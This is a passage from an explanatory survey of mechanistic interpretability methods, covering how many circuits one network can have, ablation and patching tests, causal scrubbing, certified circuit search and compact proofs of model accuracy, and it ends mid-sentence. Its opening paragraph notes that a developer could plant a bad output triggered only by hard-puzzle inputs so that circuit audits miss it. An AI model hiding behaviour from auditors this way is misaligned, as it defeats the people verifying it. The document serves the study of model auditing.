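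Worst-case theorems cover every possible network, including networks that encode puzzles. Training might produce networks whose circuits are easier to find, and Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle, although they think the evidence so far is against it. But a developer who wants to hide a bad output does not have to rely on training. They could use the construction that turns formulas into networks to make that output appear only when the input solves a hard puzzle. The worst case is therefore more relevant to an auditor who suspects sabotage than to a researcher who wants to know how a model compares dates.

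### How many circuits one network can have

If a model has two paths that can each produce the answer alone, a method like ACDC may discard whichever it tests first and keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of testing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training can create such redundancy, because gradient descent tends to spread a prediction across several components when the data have a hierarchical structure.

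Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network computed XOR, the parity of its two inputs, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team looked for explanations in two ways.

When they began with circuits, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if we count 1 and 2 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2. Some readings failed because they did not fit later neurons, but an average of 535.8 complete readings per circuit survived, or 45,543 in total.

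When they began with algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They called a match perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings but did not make the explanation unique. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

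These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if one only adds a connection that has no effect, and many readings may differ in a single gate. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. They also undercounted by ignoring readings in which several neurons share a gate. In larger models, the mappings between algorithm and network can be far more flexible, so it is unclear whether a match means anything.

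### Circuits that change with the prompt

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces much of the variation between results to the model itself. Even when the researchers measured the effect of each component in GPT-2 Small exactly, a component's importance varied from one input to another. Any method that averages importance scores over a limited number of prompts and then applies a cut-off can therefore return a different circuit for a new sample of prompts. The comparison gave every connection equal weight, so the changes might be confined to the less important ones.

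Better methods can reduce this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents CEAP, a method whose circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as an established method's did. The researchers still had to search separately for each sentence template, because different templates activated different circuits. A circuit that explains a behaviour in one wording may therefore not explain it in another.

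The circuit found also depends on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the prompt wording, the type of ablation, the measure of success and other defensible settings. The circuits in GPT-2 Small were more stable than random circuits of the same size (instability of 0.27 versus 0.42), so they did contain information. But their functions agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

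The choice of ablation alone can hide components of a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives an example in which either of two components is enough to produce an answer. Disrupting one has no effect because the other still produces the answer, so this test finds neither. If we instead disrupt the whole model and restore either one, the answer returns, so this second test finds both. When the answer requires both components, the first test finds both and the second finds neither.

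Sometimes the circuit changes because the model itself works differently on different inputs. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, addition problems with one to eight digits in each number. Sun scored every connection by how much removing it hurt performance, then compared the rankings for all 64 combinations of lengths. The rankings fell into about five families. The model used a different circuit when the first number was longer than when the second was, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%. An auditor who had explained the circuit for only one family would know little about the others.

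### Deciding whether two explanations are the same

Two circuits can look different and still carry out the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, creates variants of each model by changing parts outside the circuit, then compares the models' internal activations, so nobody has to write the algorithm down. The score is near 1 if a model resembles the other model's variants as closely as its own.

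Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Variants of the same solution scored high with one another. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting methods.

They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia family. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one. However, Sun and Toneva needed to know which components belonged to the circuit to create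 the variants, so researchers would still have to find a circuit before using the test.

If two models use the same algorithm and one is safe, the other might not be. The 600 hand-built models and their variants only had to reach 96% accuracy, so two models with the same interpretation could still make different mistakes.

### When several explanations are a problem

Having more than one explanation does not prevent verification if each is exact. The toy network from the beginning has two equivalent formulas, and a proof that its output never exceeds 2 can use either without settling which one the network "really" uses. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

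The trouble starts when explanations agree only on the inputs that someone has tested. Consider these two circuits:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Circuits A and B both compute XOR perfectly when the inputs are 0 or 1. Suppose a network adds A and B and answers "yes" if the total exceeds 0.5. On all four test inputs, each circuit alone gives the same answer as the whole network. For the input (0.5, 0.5), however, A is 1 and B is 0, so the network answers "yes", but an auditor who had found only B would predict "no". Finding a second circuit is useful here because inputs on which the two disagree are good ones to test next.

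Redundancy is a greater problem for claims that a model *cannot* do something. If we disable one circuit that produces a dangerous answer, another may still produce it. Counting the sufficient circuits for a single known input is #P-complete, and for a language model a list of them would probably be too long to write down. A proof could avoid listing them by bounding how much any combination of the remaining parts can add to the output.

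## Testing a circuit, from ablation to formal guarantee

Researchers usually test a circuit by changing activations inside the network and checking whether the output responds as it should if the circuit is correct. Bounding the effect of everything outside the circuit requires a proof, which few attempt.

### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c. Neuron u computes a + b, neuron v computes c + 10, and the output is u + v − 10. For the input (1, 2, 3), u is 3, v is 13 and the output is 6. We can ablate v in several ways:

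- *Zero ablation* sets v to 0. The output becomes −7, which is not the sum of any three digits.
- *Mean ablation* sets v to its average over all inputs, 14.5. The output becomes 7.5, which is also impossible but less extreme.
- *Resample ablation*, also known as activation patching, copies v from a run on another input. For (4, 5, 6), v is 16, so the output becomes 9, the correct sum of 1, 2 and 6.

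Zero ablation removes the constant 10 along with the digit, although the rest of the network relies on that constant. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between inputs. Some researchers add random noise to the input instead. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) warns that noise and zeros can push a model far outside its normal activation range. The output may then change for reasons unrelated to the ablated part's function.

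### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 Small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used sentences that name two people and stop just before the recipient of an object. If Mary and John went to the store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which work in three main steps:

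1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

They found the heads by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value from another sentence, but only along chosen routes. For example, patching only the direct route from a head to the model's output separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

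To test the whole circuit, they applied mean ablation to every head outside it. The averages came from sentences with three unrelated names, so ablation preserved the information that a name should come next, but not which name or whether one was repeated. In this test, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's average score difference between the right and wrong names.

The test left the MLP layers intact. Removing all but the first made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit explains how attention heads move names but not what the MLP layers contribute.

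### A score that depends on the test

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable settings, and the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score below 0% means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, and a score above 100% means that it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

Ablating individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit as connections at particular token positions, so ablating at that level matches their claim most closely, but it gave a median score well over 100%. Replacing the ablated values with resampled ones instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that mention "John" before "Mary" than on sentences with the reverse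 order.

The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model's scores for the two names are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

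The variation between sentences is a more serious problem than the average. The circuit did not match the model on many individual sentences, and errors in opposite directions partly cancelled in the average. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Miller and colleagues also showed that the correct circuit depends partly on the choice of ablation. One of their test models, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, uses information about token positions that is the same for every input. The circuit must include the connection that carries this information under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but can omit it under resampling, which leaves the information intact. Conmy and colleagues had found that ACDC did poorly on such models with resampled values, but they had compared its results with the circuit that zero ablation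 requires. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resampling requires as the reference, ACDC recovered it perfectly.

The size of the circuit depends on the faithfulness score that researchers accept. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, on the indirect-object task, a model needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. Published circuits can also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two known circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

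### Backup heads

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name began copying it. They called these backup name-mover heads.

Suppose the regular heads contribute 3 points to the right name's score, and the backup heads contribute 2.5 points once the regular ones are ablated. Ablating the regular heads then lowers the score by only 0.5, which understates their normal contribution by a factor of six. Ablating the backup heads alone has no effect, because they are inactive while the regular heads work. To show that a model *cannot* produce an answer after we disable a mechanism, we therefore have to account for parts that are inactive in the intact model.

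### Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. An interchange intervention tests a claim about what a part stores. We might claim that the network that adds digits first computes a + b and stores the result in u. We run it on (4, 5, 6), where u is 9, and copy that value into u during a run on (1, 2, 3). If the claim is right, the second run should output 9 + 3 = 12, and it does.

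But the false claim that u stores b + c, to which the network then adds a, passes the same test, because 5 + 6 + 1 is also 12. To distinguish the two claims, we can take u from (4, 5, 9) instead. The false claim now predicts 5 + 9 + 1 = 15, but the network still outputs 12.

Interchange interventions are part of the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) presents as a foundation for finding algorithms that faithfully simplify a network. Researchers must propose an algorithm before they can run these tests. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss structure that exists in the network.

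Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses a hypothesis to work out which activations we can swap without changing the behaviour. If u matters only through the sum a + b, then in a run on (1, 2, 3) we can replace u with its value from (3, 0, 7), where the sum is also 3. If v matters only through c, we can take v from (8, 8, 3). The output should still be 6, and it is. Under the false hypothesis that v records only whether c is odd, we could also take v from (8, 8, 7), but the output would then be 10.

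Causal scrubbing makes random swaps of this kind throughout the network and measures how much of the behaviour remains. It is stricter than ablating everything outside a circuit, because it also tests whether the parts inside the circuit do what they are supposed to do. Redwood Research applied it to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

In its full form, the method treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that this is often impractical because deep models have so many paths.

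### Interpretability illusions

A patching experiment can succeed even when the model does not use the patched part. Suppose a model's answer is always +1 or −1. The model stores the answer in neuron r and outputs r + 2q, where neuron q is 0 on every input. Neuron p also holds the answer, but no later part of the model uses it.

A researcher who suspects that a direction mixing p and q carries the answer might patch only that direction. The values of (p, q) are (−1, 0) on an input with the answer −1 and (1, 0) on an input with the answer +1. If the researcher patches the direction in which p and q rise equally, copying its value from the second input to the first, (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The output is then −1 + 2 = +1, as if the direction carried the answer. But the model never uses p, and no input makes q equal 1, so the patch has created a mechanism that does not operate in normal use.

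Researchers call such misleading results interpretability illusions. Another kind appears when the inputs change. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Friedman and others in which explanations seemed faithful on the data used to find them but did not hold on other data.

### Why passing these tests proves so little

All these methods try a limited number of inputs and replacement values. One clear failure can refute an exact claim, but no number of successes establishes it for untested inputs and interventions. Suppose the network that adds digits has one more neuron, which changes the output only for (7, 7, 7). A hundred random tests would miss it 90% of the time.

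A search for the worst case, such as VPD's adversarial ablations, exposes more failures but has the same limit.

### Calling a verifier inside the search

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace samples with continuous regions and use a neural network verifier to prove that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a region. Let G be the network and C the circuit, and let δ be the largest difference in output that we accept. They define three kinds of guarantee:

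- *Input robustness.* With the parts outside the circuit fixed at constants such as zero, |C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region.
- *Patching robustness.* The circuit runs on a fixed input x, and the parts outside it take the values they would have on another input z. The circuit's output stays within δ of G(x) for every z in the region.
- *Minimality.* The circuit contains no superfluous parts, in one of several senses.

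Verifiers work on a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the original network and a copy of the circuit into one network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the original network runs on an input z and supplies the values for the parts missing from the circuit.

The search itself resembles ACDC, but a proof decides whether each part can go:

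1. Begin with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Remove one part, working backwards from the output.
3. Ask the verifier whether the smaller circuit still agrees with the network throughout the region.
4. If it does, leave the part out. Otherwise, put it back. Then continue with the next part.

Hadad and colleagues used a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on four small vision networks. One classifies handwritten digits and has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. The other three are for classifying everyday objects, classifying traffic signs and steering a taxiing aircraft. Their circuits are made up of filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. Each circuit had to work for three images and for every image within a small distance of any of them. The standard method ran the same search but checked only the three images.

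| Task | Parts in the network | Average size, standard circuit | Average size, certified circuit | Standard circuits that hold across the region | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
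| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold across the region, and they are only slightly larger than the standard ones. The standard search took less than half a second per circuit. It was a weak baseline because it tested circuits only on unaltered images. A search that included deliberately altered images would probably have produced more robust circuits, though still without a proof of their robustness.

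The circuits stayed small partly because the regions were small. In the table's results for handwritten digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For the aircraft network, raising the limit from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters, almost the entire network. In these experiments, guarantees that covered more inputs came with longer explanations.

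The certificate is also limited because, for the classifiers, it bounds only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 points for digits and objects. If the network scores the correct class at 8 and a wrong one at 7, a certified circuit could score them at 6 and 9 and give the wrong answer. In a separate experiment on digits, Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to keep scoring higher than the original runner-up. Under that requirement, 73% of the standard circuits held across the region.

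For patching robustness, they compared certified circuits with ones found by zero and mean ablation. On everyday objects, only 46% of the zero-ablation circuits and 33% of the mean-ablation circuits were robust, excluding the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. On average, the certified circuits took 90 minutes to find and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, at a strict tolerance of 0.1. But on digits, the certified circuits averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for zero ablation, so a guarantee does not always require a larger circuit.

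### What it means for a circuit to be minimal

A circuit can contain superfluous parts even if we cannot remove any one of them alone. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines the outputs of six parts by XOR. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ and 0. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the whole network computes x₂.

The circuit made of x₂, x₁ and x₁ also computes x₂, and removing any one part breaks it. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves x₂, which is correct on its own. The circuit made of x₁ and (x₁ XOR x₂) is also correct, and removing any part or group of parts breaks it. It is still twice as large as the smallest circuit, which is x₂ alone.

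The step-by-step search gets stuck in such cases because adding a part to a correct circuit can make it wrong. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts never makes a correct circuit wrong, the search ends in a circuit that would become wrong if any part or group of parts were removed. They also prove that this condition holds when a correct circuit is one that meets a combination of input and patching robustness, provided that any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region could also come from a single input.

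That condition can easily fail. In the toy network with hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first neuron reaches 2 at (1, 1) and the second reaches 1 at (1, 0), but no input produces both values.

Under the same condition, one can also put a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit without finding it. Suppose the verifier shows that removing parts 1 and 2 together breaks the network, and so does removing parts 3 and 4 together. Every correct circuit must then contain at least one part from each pair, so it has at least two parts. In experiments on images of digits, the size of some circuits matched a bound of this kind, which proves that no smaller circuit exists for the image and region tested.

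### Certifying the search instead of the circuit

A certified circuit may still change if someone repeats the search with different examples. Anani and colleagues address this problem by certifying the decisions about which parts to include. They count adding, removing or replacing one example as an edit, and aim to show that up to r edits cannot change a decision. Their method works with any algorithm that finds circuits:

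1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the algorithm on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each part ends up in the circuit.
4. Include a part if its share of the runs is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 95%, and exclude it if the share of runs without it is. Treat all other parts as undecided and leave them out of the circuit as well.

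The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If someone edits r examples, a run deletes all of them with probability pʳ, and the edits then make no difference to that run. So r edits can change a part's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A part that begins above τ keeps its majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½, which gives

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the fraction is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. It holds with 99.9% confidence and not with certainty, because the shares are estimates from random runs.

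Anani and colleagues say the circuit provably remains unchanged, but the calculation shows only that the majority stays the same. Suppose a part appears in every run, and someone adds an example that makes the algorithm drop that part from any run that includes the example. With p = 0.6, the example is missing from 60% of the runs, so the part keeps its majority. But it falls below the 95% threshold and drops out of the circuit as undecided.

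On ResNet-101, a large image classifier, certified circuits for 100 classes recognised 95% of the images in their own class, using 34% of the channels. Uncertified circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels. The 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because they could reuse most of the computation.

The method also works on GPT-2 Small, where the algorithm chose among 32,491 connections. On the indirect-object task, certified and uncertified circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones used 12.9% of the connections instead of 30%, with a guarantee for nine edits. On a task about comparing years, the certified circuits used 1% instead of 4%, with a guarantee for 50 edits to a set of 100 prompts.

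The guarantee for 50 edits required a deletion probability of 0.99, so each run used one prompt on average. An algorithm that ignored the prompts and always returned the same connections would be perfectly stable, so stability is not evidence that a circuit matches the model. On a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits disagreed with the network on at least 87% of those images. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a bias towards that class would raise its accuracy.

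### What keeps the proofs away from language models

The certified search on the network for everyday objects took about 41 seconds per filter. At that speed, checking each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections once would take about 15 days, so the number of verifier calls is not the main obstacle.

But each call would take far longer, because the verifier has to analyze the full model as well as the circuit. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, while the vision transformers in this year's verification contest had at most 76,000. Anani and colleagues avoid this problem by rerunning the search without verifying the model, but they have not yet tested their method on larger language models.

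Since each call covers the full model, certifying a circuit still requires the work of verifying the original network. It could save work later if auditors use the same circuit to prove many properties. For example, if a circuit's score for the right answer never falls below 10 within a region, and is always within 2 points of the network's score there, then the network's score never falls below 8 in that region. Proving the bound of 10 involves only the circuit, which may be much smaller than the network.

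Choosing a region is an added problem for text. A slightly altered photograph is still a photograph, but most points near a word's position in a language model's input space do not correspond to any word. A verifier could reject a good circuit because of an input nobody can type, and the region may leave out a paraphrase that people use.

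## Proofs built from a reverse-engineered algorithm

Researchers can also reverse engineer a network first and then write a proof that uses the explanation to reduce the computation needed. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation this saves. They chose a task small enough that they could also run the network on every input and compare the computation each method needed.

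### Finding the largest of four numbers

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. It is a transformer with a single attention head, no MLP layer and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

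All 151 networks use the same algorithm:

1. The head attends more to larger numbers. Each step up, such as from 41 to 42, multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4.
2. The head copies what it attends to, so the largest number gets the highest score.

For the input (10, 42, 40, 20), 42 gets about 92% of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The order of the numbers and the direct path around the head have little effect. Inputs like (41, 42, 41, 41) are harder, because 42 gets only 53% of the weight. The answer then depends on the exact entries in the head's OV table, which determines what the head copies, and describing the head as copying doesn't specify those entries.

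The attention pattern is simple, which can be measured with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD splits a table of numbers into components, each of which is one column multiplied by one row, and sorts them by size. The QK table determines where the head attends, and its largest component is about 620 times the size of the next. The values in that component barely depend on which number comes last in the input, and they rise steadily with the number the head might attend to.

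### A general argument and a computation

Each proof puts a lower bound on a network's accuracy and has two parts. The first is a procedure C that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy for *any* weights in this architecture. The argument and a record of running C on a particular network together prove a bound for that network.

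The argument is short and is the same for every network, so the length of the proof depends almost entirely on how long C runs. C could always return 0, which would be fast and correct but useless. It could also run the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which would give the exact accuracy but take much longer.

Gross and colleagues used their explanation to design faster procedures, but if the explanation were wrong, C would return a bound that was low but still valid. This is not yet a complete formal proof, because they only sketched some of the arguments and left accounting for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic to future work.

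### Reducing the number of cases

The first reduction in computation is possible because attention computes a weighted average. A mixture of two numbers cannot move the answer further from the correct one than the worse of the two could alone. If the network returns 42 for (10, 10, 42, 20), (30, 30, 42, 20) and a few similar inputs, it must also return 42 for (10, 30, 42, 20). C therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other, which leaves fewer than 90,000 combinations. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

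To go below that, they used the discovery that attention falls off quickly for numbers below the maximum. In the network they studied most closely, a number far below the maximum could raise a wrong answer's score by about 43 points if it received all the attention. The maximum usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points. A number one below the maximum gets about a third of the maximum's weight, so it could add about 13 points to a wrong answer and overturn that lead. A number four below can add only about 0.3 points.

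In the sub-cubic proof, C can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume the worst about them. It counts an input as wrong if its two largest numbers are close, although the network gets most such inputs right.

Assuming the worst about whatever remains unexplained is a form of ablation that Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose the main mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 7 points, and the other parts add between −2 and 3 points depending on the input, with an average of 0.5. Mean ablation gives a lead of 7.5, which is a fair summary but not a guarantee. Pessimal ablation gives a lead of 5, and since that is above zero, the right answer wins on every input the calculation covers.

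The worst case can be far too pessimistic if C handles the parts separately. Suppose we need the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where each variable has two possible values:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f, depending on x | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 |
| g, depending on z | −10 or −9 | 0 or 1 |

The smallest possible value of f + g is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives a lower bound of 0 + (−10) = −10, which is too low because f is smallest at y = 2 and g at y = 1. The "mean+diff trick" gives a tighter bound by first averaging f over x, which gives 10.5 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2. The smallest sum of this average and g is 0.5. Since f is never more than 0.5 below its average, the bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

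The trick handles x, y and z in pairs, never all three at once. With 64 values for each, it takes a few passes over 4,096 pairs instead of one pass over 262,144 triples. It works well when f barely depends on x, and the explanation shows which parts of the network have this property. Without the trick, the average bound from the sub-cubic proof falls from 70% to 35%.

### More understanding, shorter proofs, weaker bounds

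Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the structure the proof assumes were correct. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. A brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof splits the network into three tables of 64 × 64 entries and two of 64 × 4, so it needs 12,800 numbers, which rounds to 2¹⁴.

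They tried 102 proof strategies on every network. The table shows averages for six of the strategies, with compute rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the QK table reduced to its main components | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
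| The same, without multiplying out the QK matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
| The same, also without multiplying out the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof uses about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 loses 25 more points. The proofs in the last two rows scale best as the network grows, but at this size they use hardly any less computation than the sub-cubic proof.

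The proofs that use more understanding are shorter but give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute the worse bounds to compression, because a description that leaves out more of the network gives a proof less information to use. Among proofs of the same kind, better understanding does improve the bound. The closer a network's QK table was to a single component, the better the bound tended to be.

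Every strategy had to compute all 4,096 entries of the OV table. Gross and colleagues knew that the head copies numbers, but not how the weights produce a table that does this. They see this gap as one reason they could not shorten that part of the proof.

### Errors with no known structure

The drop from 67.5% to 31.6% comes from how the QK table, a product of four matrices, was bounded. After removing the main components, which they understood, Gross and colleagues still had to bound the effect of everything left over. In the network they studied most closely, two leftover entries in the same row never differed by more than 1.85. Increasing a number by one changes the table's entries by about 7, so the leftover differences are at most about a quarter of that.

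But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the work the proof is supposed to avoid. Cheaper methods give much larger bounds:

| How C bounds the leftovers | Bound | Size in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out three and assume the worst for the last | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest factors by which each matrix can stretch its input | 43 | 6 |
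| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, the proof cannot rule out that the head attends more to a number 13 below the maximum than to the maximum. In this network, replacing the bound of 5.7 with 97 cut the guaranteed accuracy from 64% to 29%.

These bounds are so loose because small errors usually cancel. Suppose an entry is the sum of 32 terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1 without any pattern. The sum is typically about 0.6 in size, but unless we add up the terms we have to allow for 3.2, nearly six times as much. If the same thing happens in three multiplications in a row, the bound is about 180 times too large.

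Depth makes this worse, because each layer can enlarge the errors from the layers before it. Suppose a network has 20 layers and the explanation of each is off by at most 0.01. If no layer can enlarge an error, the total error is at most 0.2. If each layer might double the errors it receives, the bound on the total exceeds 10,000, even if the real errors remain tiny.

*BlockCert* (2025) applies this kind of calculation to TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model. It combines each block's error with its Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the block can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The researchers measured the errors on a set of test prompts and could not prove useful limits for all blocks over the full input space, so they describe the result as conditional and do not claim a guarantee for every input.

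Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, a proof has to calculate the cancellation in detail or accept a bound that may be useless. They suggest that researchers might instead estimate what typically happens, but this would give up the guarantee.

### Combining rearrangements

The same method can expose gaps in an explanation. A network with one hidden layer can learn to combine any two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and use ReLU neurons to multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that the neurons instead respond to particular sets of rearrangements, called cosets.

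Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. In their explanation, the neurons form groups built from a small set of vectors that the rearrangements only swap among themselves. An ideal network of this kind favours the right answer by the same margin for every input. Their proof uses this as follows:

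1. Label each neuron with its role and build the ideal network from the labels.
2. Run the ideal network once to find the right answer's lead, which applies to all 14,400 input pairs.
3. Bound the difference between the scores of the real and ideal networks.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 trained networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave a bound of zero for about half. Many of those networks deviated from the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the expected neurons. The proof built from the coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network.

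A zero bound does not show that an explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset explanation is partly right, and that their proof may have been too pessimistic about what the explanation leaves open. But they found that intervention tests used to support the explanation gave similar results on a network where it cannot hold. A tight bound is much stronger evidence than passing such tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge the accuracy and simplicity of explanations obtained by any method.

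### Adding with rectangles

The network that finds the largest number has no MLP layer, which avoids one of the hardest parts of a normal transformer. Ten 100 × 100 matrices applied one after another can be replaced by a single matrix of 10,000 entries. With a ReLU between each matrix and the next, they can't be combined this way, and a full description may need all 100,000 entries.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a 512-neuron MLP layer in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, meaning it returns the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked its behaviour only by running it on every input.

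Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with one rectangle per neuron. For a frequency k and a possible answer c, the area is

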